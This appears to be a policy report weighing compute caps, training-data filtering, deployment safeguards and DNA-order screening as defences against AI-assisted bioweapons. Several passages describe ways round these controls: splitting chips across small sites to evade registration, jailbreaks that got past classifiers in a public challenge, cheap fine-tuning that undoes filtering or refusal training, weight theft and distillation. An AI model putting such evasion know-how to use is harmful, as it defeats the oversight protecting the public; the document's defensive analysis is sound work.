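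Inspectors would have to count many training runs that the treaty permits, and these might take up most of their work. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. By mid-2025, at least 324 models had passed 10^23 FLOP and 50 to 100 had passed 10^24, so more than 200 fell between those two levels. Inspectors would also have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which are probably more numerous.

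To catch secret violations, a treaty body also has to know which organisations could make a forbidden run, including those that have never trained a large model. There are many more than twelve such organisations. At the price Scher and colleagues give, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, which thousands of companies and most governments could afford. They would also need staff who can manage a large run. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, but repeating published methods at a smaller scale takes less skill.

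The cloud business is concentrated, which makes this more manageable. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An organisation without its own chips would probably have to rent from one of a few large companies, and a treaty could require those companies to check who their customers are and what those customers run. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer checks.

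### How many chips a forbidden run needs

At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100 chips perform about 10^22 operations a week, or 1.3 × 10^23 in 13 weeks. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 77 times larger, so finishing it in 13 weeks would take about 1,230 chips (77 × 16). The number of chips needed is proportional to the cap. The table also gives the cost of buying the chips at about $31,000 each, the mid-2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16.

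| Cap (FLOP) | H100 chips to reach it in 13 weeks | Cost of the chips | Known models above it by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 12,300 | $380 million | About 2 |
| 10^25 | 1,230 | $38 million | 33 to 55 |
| 10^24 | 123 | $3.8 million | 50 to 100 |
| 10^23 | 12 | $0.4 million | At least 324 |

The calculation assumes that the chips run at half their maximum speed and use 8-bit numbers, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. A violator willing to take a year would need fewer chips, about 310, to reach 10^25 FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 is about half as fast, so a developer would need twice as many.

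These numbers are small compared with the world's supply of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. In theory, that would be enough for about 16,000 simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of this compute. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

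Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the supply of computing power from newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months.

Large developers would pose a different problem from small ones, because everybody knows where their main data centres are and inspectors would instead have to work out what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that a company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could make dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so by the arithmetic used here the company could make several hundred such runs at once if each lasted 13 weeks. A forbidden run could therefore occupy less than one chip in a hundred.

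### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a cap is lowered. Inspectors can track new chips and, in the worst case, cut the power at a monitored site, however low the cap is. But as hidden sites get smaller, inspectors have to check more ordinary buildings.

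The smallest site that satellites reliably find has the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s and draws around 10 megawatts. It could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 13 weeks. If satellites were the only means of detection, that would be roughly the lowest cap a treaty could enforce against a 13-week run. This is far above the range that the novice criterion suggests. A site just small enough to escape notice could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 11 days.

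The figure of 10,000 is based on a single study, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But none of the sites in the study were deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

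Electricity records are also less useful for finding small clusters. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. But 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power. Scher and colleagues, who are more optimistic about enforcement in general, also say it is unclear whether inspectors could find 1,000 chips and that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

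Sales records can narrow the search. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of about 20 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect many of the rest to be traceable. But if 1% of the roughly one million chips they consider unaccounted for ended up in one secret project, that project could finish eight runs of 10^25 FLOP every 13 weeks.

Diversion on that scale is plausible. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $31,000 each, that would be nearly 100,000 H100s, although the shipments probably included complete servers and other chips. Nobody can tell from trade data who has the chips or what they use them for.

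### The 16-chip registration rule

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would make large unregistered groups of chips illegal. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every group with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility, and it would update its register every 90 days. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. Inspectors who found 100 undeclared chips would not have to prove that anyone had used them for training.

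The original rule left a gap, because somebody could spread thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and train one model over the internet. The treaty already forbade this, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny any connection to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to the rule, under which a group must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Without this limit, a violator could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed and fit more of them into each site.

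MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs than anyone has tried. MIRI concludes that such a project would almost certainly be discovered, since it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each one.

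This argument is much weaker for a low cap. A violator with 16 chips at each site and no loss of efficiency would need 77 sites to reach 10^25 FLOP in 13 weeks, and eight to reach 10^24. Slow connections would raise both numbers, but 80 sites would still need far fewer technicians than tens of thousands of sites, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

With a cap of 10^23 FLOP, a group of chips too small to register could exceed the cap within months, so a violator would not need to hide or divide anything. The registration limit therefore has to fall along with the cap. Sixteen chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. For every violation to take that long, the limit could be 160 chips with a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but it would have to be one or two chips with a cap of 10^23.

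Scher and colleagues say their limit might have to fall to eight chips, and that each reduction makes the chips harder to gather and monitor. A limit of one or two chips would cover many university laboratories and small companies. Unless governments are willing to set the limit that low, 10^24 FLOP is probably about the lowest cap that a registration rule can support.

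## Removing hazardous material from training data

A compute cap keeps a model from learning to help with weapons by limiting how much it can learn overall. With pretraining data filtering, the developer instead removes hazardous material from the training data and trains a model of any size on the rest. In small experiments, filtering kept models from learning much of what they would otherwise have learned about hazardous biology, with little effect on their other abilities. But anyone who has a model's parameters and suitable text can cheaply restore much of that knowledge through further training.

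### How filtering works

The developer first decides what counts as hazardous. This is hard because a paper on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

The developer then screens the training data. Because a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, screening may start with a keyword search, which takes little compute. A classifier, a small model that scores how hazardous a text looks, then checks the flagged documents, and the developer discards those that score above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones.

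Next, the developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining documents. Finally, the developer tests it on both hazardous and ordinary subjects, ideally alongside an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering has to come before training because knowledge is hard to remove afterward. "Unlearning" methods adjust a finished model to suppress its knowledge of a subject, but a short round of fine-tuning usually restores it.

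### The experiments of 2025

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage, so it removed only 4.96% there. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

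The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a fine-tuning run of that length costs about $50 if the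 attacker already has the text.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). The unfiltered model knew little about these subjects to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about models that are good enough to be dangerous. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect.

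Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy can be misleading. Of the six kinds they compared, a large model following written instructions was best at recognising hazardous sample documents. Yet when they added it to their chosen filter as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about hazardous subjects than one trained without any filter. AI models had generated the sample documents, which may not have resembled real training data. A regulator therefore has to test the models trained with a filter, not just the filter's accuracy on samples.

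Chen and colleagues reported one score for all the hazardous material, and the other main experiments did not cover chemical weapons. So the evidence for filtering is mainly about biology.

### Larger models

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering removes proportionally more knowledge as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. In the largest model, removing documents left as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model would get from about one-thirtieth of the compute, while removing only the words and phrases reduced that to one seven-thousandth.

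In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology among the subjects. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects and so lose more when a subject is missing.

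These ratios allow a rough comparison with a cap. The speculative estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the ratios held for a model of that size, document filtering would leave it knowing as much about the removed subject as an unfiltered model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the strictest published cap. With token filtering, the equivalent would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, far below that cap. Either ratio might be higher at that size if the trend continues. But Rathi and Radford calculated the ratios from how well models predict medical text, and a large model could make up for missing facts by reasoning better.

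Nobody has published a controlled test anywhere near that scale. By the usual approximation, each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, probably thousands of times less than Opus 4. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it for biology, gpt-oss still scored about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Outsiders have no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they can't tell how much better it would have done with the missing material.

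Scale could also make filtering harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, so that the filter missed a lot, the filtered models did as well on the subjects it was meant to remove as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

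The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed too. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training to recover the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Developers may be able to make recovery harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly trained a model to get worse at medical text while it learned from filtered data. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

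### Controlling biological data at the source

Some developers of biological design tools already filter their training data. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, but *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the model's developers left out viruses that can infect human cells, which made its predictions about human viruses worse. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins, with a similar result.

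Filtering the training data of protein models is selective but easy to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and fine-tuning on the missing data, most of which is public, restored nearly all of the lost skill for less than $80 of computing time.

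*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the data instead of relying on each developer to leave it out. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
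| BDL-1 | General make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity and credentials |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening beforehand |

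At the top two levels, scientists would bring their code to a secure computing site instead of downloading the data. Anyone who trained a model there on highly hazardous data would be barred from taking the model's parameters away. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

The idea has broad support, but this particular scheme has less than some coverage implied. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed data controls in general, after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that a statement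 from the conference needed the support of at least 10% of attendees. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also favours tiered access but says it is unclear how much data the controls would have to cover.

The proposal covers only newly created data, which leaves a large gap. It could restrict access to data from future experiments on dangerous traits, but anyone could still fine-tune an open biology model on viral sequences that are already public. Whether that is enough depends on which kind of data matters most. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the main danger comes from experiments linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if sequences turned out to be sufficient. Maiwald and colleagues offer some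 support for the approach. Their models learned little about a viral family without data on it, so controls on new data could work for families that scientists have barely studied.

Critics worry that restricting pathogen data could harm public health. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials may need the data earlier, to find out whether an outbreak is significant.

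### Where filtering falls short

Filtering can't stop a model from using a hazardous document it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied passages containing the answers, their filtered models answered well. Adding a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text made the models resist this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied documents.

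A model might also work out facts that its developer removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents with only occasional scraps of French. Biological facts are probably harder to reconstruct, since many facts about a virus come only from experiments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats whether models can work out removed facts as an open question.

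The most serious difficulty is that most of what a novice needs to know is ordinary biology. The tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial included cell culture and liquid handling, which students learn in many fields. Removing these subjects from the training data would make a model far less useful to biologists, but leaving them in would let it help novices with them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, which pushes developers toward removing whole subjects despite the greater loss to biologists. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering out medicine reduced scores on medical exams to about chance and also slightly weakened the models in biology.

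Developers may be able to limit this drawback by storing hazardous knowledge in removable parts of a model. Roland and colleagues added a small module for each sensitive subject and directed most of what the model learned about that subject into it. A company could then give trusted virologists the full model and everyone else a version without the virology module, all from one training run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the more strictly a similar method separated the knowledge, the less capable the full model was in the restricted subject. An open-weight developer would have to delete the module before release, so outside virologists could not use it either.

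Filtering does not constrain a developer who chooses not to do it. A state with a secret weapons programme could train on whatever it liked, including its own unpublished research. Carelessness may be more common than bad intent. O'Brien reported in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* having seen little from developers of open models about filtering their data.

### Filtering compared with a cap

Society loses less from filtering than from a cap. Filtering mainly weakens models in biology and chemistry, while a cap also holds back programming, mathematics, translation and everything else that improves with scale.

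A filtering rule would have to bind more people than a compute cap. Only developers who can assemble enough chips can break a cap, but a filtering rule would have to cover every developer whose model might be good enough to help an attacker, including those below the cap, and anyone who fine-tunes an open model or builds a biological design tool. Both measures fail against private attackers if one developer openly releases a dangerous model, but many more developers could do so by ignoring a filtering rule than by exceeding a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

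Compliance is also harder to check. Monitoring chips doesn't reveal what text a model is learning from, so inspectors would also need the training data, which companies guard closely. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that developers avoid revealing details of their training for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could then run an approved filter on the data for a small fraction of the training cost and test the finished model. Filtering would therefore be fairly easy to add to a strict cap, but enforcing it without a cap would require inspections almost as intrusive as the cap's.

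Once a model's parameters are public, a filter is also easier to undo than a cap. The longest fine-tuning run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. An attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training text, which O'Brien and colleagues think could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. With that much money, an attacker could fine-tune a small model to add narrow skills, but could not give it the general ability of a model trained with 100 times as much compute. However, a cap also weakens as training gets cheaper.

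The effect of filtering lasts longer in a closed model, because outsiders can't freely change its parameters. For open-weight models, filtering makes more sense as an extra condition under a cap than as a replacement for one. A treaty could allow filtered models more compute, but that would be premature, because these experiments tested models on their own and none measured how much a filtered model helps a novice in a laboratory.

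## Safeguards on deployed models and on physical materials

A developer can try to keep attackers from using a model instead of limiting what the model can do. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, block those the model fails to refuse, watch accounts for misuse, and protect the model's parameters from theft. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer who placed it. If these safeguards work well enough, a compute cap sacrifices many of a model's benefits for little extra safety.

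### What each layer does

In refusal training, a developer fine-tunes a model on examples of declining dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this changes the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge, so further fine-tuning can undo the training. Prompts known as jailbreaks can also get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse.

Classifiers are separate models that screen each request and answer, blocking those about weapons. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and can use larger classifiers because no user is waiting for the result. Biologists whose work triggers the classifiers can apply for vetted access to a less restricted model. The developer checks their employer and security practices before granting it.

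| Layer | What it stops | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | People who simply ask for dangerous help | Nobody can retrain the model or trick it into answering |
| Classifiers | Dangerous exchanges that the model would not refuse | Dangerous requests look different from ordinary biology |
| Account monitoring | People who seek help over many conversations | The developer keeps records and can tell who is behind an account |
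| Vetted access | Strangers who claim to be scientists | Credentials are genuine and approved users are honest |
| Protection of weights (parameters) | Thieves who would run the model without safeguards | The defences hold against very capable attackers |
| DNA order screening | People who have a plan but still need custom DNA | Most suppliers screen, and can recognise a dangerous sequence |

Classifiers, monitoring and vetting work only while the model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls. DNA screening works whichever model an attacker used, and even if they used none. It does not protect against chemical weapons, but controls on precursor chemicals serve a similar purpose.

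### How well the classifiers work

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. Because Anthropic expects novices to need sustained help, it concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question without making the answers much worse. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker if a little help is enough, or if the attacker chooses a kind of weapon the classifiers do not target.

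In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to try to get a model protected by an early version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Their successful answers contained about 70% as many of the expected details as answers from a model without safeguards, though the four had no reason to improve an answer once it passed.

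An attacker would probably find this harder than the participants did, because Anthropic graded each attempt and told participants the results. But the classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to get past.

Anthropic also tested near-final classifiers on about 10,000 prompts that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the prompts. This is good evidence that they stop jailbreaks already in circulation, but weaker evidence that they would stop new ones. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. Before the release, testers found a few that might have worked, and the company said it had a fix for each.

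Developers can fix weaknesses in a classifier quickly. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour and evaluation took another one or two, although deploying a new classifier can take days. Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. That could still mean 18 to 36 days in six months, so the safeguards also depend on monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

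### False alarms for biologists

The retraining also made the classifier block more harmless questions. Its false-alarm rate on a test of graduate-level biology rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more harmless examples in the training data would reduce the false alarms.

The trade-off became sharper with stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help a malicious user. When a classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead. An update in August 2026 reduced these switches by about 85%, mainly for health questions, students and clinicians. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, so the 85% figure is a poor measure of working biologists' experience.

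Vetted access is meant to close this gap but so far reaches few people. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company has enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its Mythos models. Other biologists and chemists can use only its Opus models for their research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

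The safeguards already act like a cap for many biologists, who have to use a weaker model, though everyone else keeps the stronger one.

### Five cases from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used the company's models for work that could support biological weapons development. All five involved covert access from places where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic believes that no other company had published such evidence about its own platform.

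| Work | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, at a military institute | Blocked the grant application, which prompted an investigation | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
| How viruses related to smallpox resist immunity | Did not block the request | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour |
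| Venom molecules, with a stated medical purpose | Mostly allowed it | A catalogue of molecules and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly allowed it | Research help, and progress reports that were deliberately vague about the agents |

Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. It withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

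The first case is the best argument for monitoring. The classifier had blocked every request about the grant, but only the later investigation revealed a platform through which dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, were using American models. An investigator can consider who is asking and what else they have asked, as well as the text that a classifier evaluates.

The same case shows that a ban may achieve little. The platform's operator was back within days, and its users continued to reach Claude. The platform also sent requests to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

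In the last three cases, the classifiers mostly did what Anthropic designed them to do, which was to keep novices from making known weapons. But these users were experts doing research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably tell which, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is to vet the users.

The cases don't show what share of misuse Anthropic detects, because nobody can count the misuse it missed. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's reading of conversations they can't see. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the US government to review new models itself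 instead of relying on voluntary consultations with the companies.

The five cases are mostly poor evidence for judging a cap based on the novice criterion, because such a cap is meant to stop amateurs and all five involved working scientists, several with state support. A cap might not have changed the bird flu case at all. That researcher started with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had cleared of giving dangerous help to novices, and Anthropic judged its help to be limited. A cap set just low enough to exclude Opus 4 could have left Sonnet 4 available.

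### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it privately, with no classifier or monitoring, and fine-tune it to stop refusing. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered two versions of this threat. In one, an attacker steals the weights for their own use. In the other, the thief releases an unprotected version widely and someone else uses it to build a weapon.

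Anthropic considered both unlikely and said that its security would make theft very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers", though the exceptions presumably include some intelligence services. A state that steals a model may learn little that its own specialists don't already know, so the second version matters more for a policy aimed at novices. It is also much harder to repair than a jailbreak, because Anthropic can retrain a classifier within days but can't retrieve copies of a model that have spread.

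Companies largely decide for themselves how much to spend on safeguards. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring companies to secure model weights, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It describes company safeguards as useful but unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

A cap would reduce the number of dangerous models that anyone could steal in future, though companies would still need to guard the existing ones.

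### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. To screen an order, the supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. Screening can stop an attacker who already has good instructions, whether from a model or elsewhere.

Screening of DNA orders in the United States was voluntary for years. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute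 of Standards and Technology has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's obvious gap is that it binds only people with federal funding. A novice working alone is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy affects them only if suppliers choose to screen everybody. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes three American researchers on its other limits. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to implement the change. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes suppliers will extend screening to all customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only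 in the United States and does not cover synthesizers already in use. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against any pandemic.

Screening could meaningfully reduce the risk without covering every supplier. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen. It adds that this target is more realistic because a few suppliers and countries dominate complex gene synthesis. But two decades of voluntary measures have not reached the target, and researchers have obtained hazardous sequences in several tests.

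Legislation could close the domestic gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bipartisan Senate bill, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. In June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Large American suppliers also support legislation because they now compete with firms that don't pay for screening. Hopkins argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that if the United States made screening a condition of selling to American customers, many foreign suppliers might adopt it without a treaty.

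*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that screening based on lists of known sequences will likely fail to detect AI-designed agents over time, and recommends screening sequences by what they do. This is mainly a problem for the expert criterion, because a novice who copies a known pathogen needs the sequences that the lists cover best.

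### What experts expect the layers to achieve

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions. The figures below are the experts' medians.

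| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Safeguards and screening together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario, or about 90%. The 0.4% figure in the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* applies only to that scenario, but it appears soon after the 1.5% figure and can be misread as a fall from it.

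The safeguards in the question were also stronger than existing ones. Experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* had to assume that frontier models must have closed weights, that developers protect them against jailbreaks, and that major economies require screening of DNA customers and orders. As of December 2026, no major economy legally requires frontier models to have closed weights, and the American screening rule covers only part of the market. The study therefore supports much stricter rules than the current ones.

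These are judgements about events that have never happened, and most participants were wrong about the one prediction that could be checked. They thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already had by April 2025. By the experts' estimates, the risk should then have risen fivefold. Yet when Active Site gave novices models of that generation, only about 5% completed its core laboratory tasks, no better than novices who had only the internet. The experts may have overestimated how much practical help a model with a high test score gives.

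*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a separate estimate of a similar order of magnitude. It models a scenario in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. This agreement only modestly supports the survey, because the model also draws on expert opinion.

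### Whether these layers make a cap unnecessary

Supporters of safeguards can argue that, unlike a cap, safeguards leave the model available to legitimate users and are easy to adjust. DNA screening also protects against attackers who use models that have already been released, which a cap cannot recall.

In the earlier invented example, 20 attackers each had a 3% chance of success with the best free model and 5% with a better, closed one, so a cap lowered the expected number of successes from 1 to 0.6. If safeguards instead kept 18 of the 20 from getting the closed model's help, the expected number would be 0.64, nearly as low. If DNA screening also halved everyone's chance, the number would fall to 0.32, and adding a cap would lower it only to 0.30.

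But the example assumes that free models do not improve. If they catch up with the closed model, all 20 attackers have a 5% chance of success, and screening reduces the expected number of successes only to 0.5. A cap that had kept the free models at their old level would still hold that number at 0.3, so the cap's extra benefit would be 0.2 instead of 0.02.

Free models have been catching up with frontier models within three to ten months. Anthropic found that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can pass on dangerous capabilities from a frontier model, including in biology, even when the outputs contain little about the subject. The safeguards that keep Claude from giving an attacker detailed help do not carry over to a model trained this way. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the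 Chinese company Alibaba.

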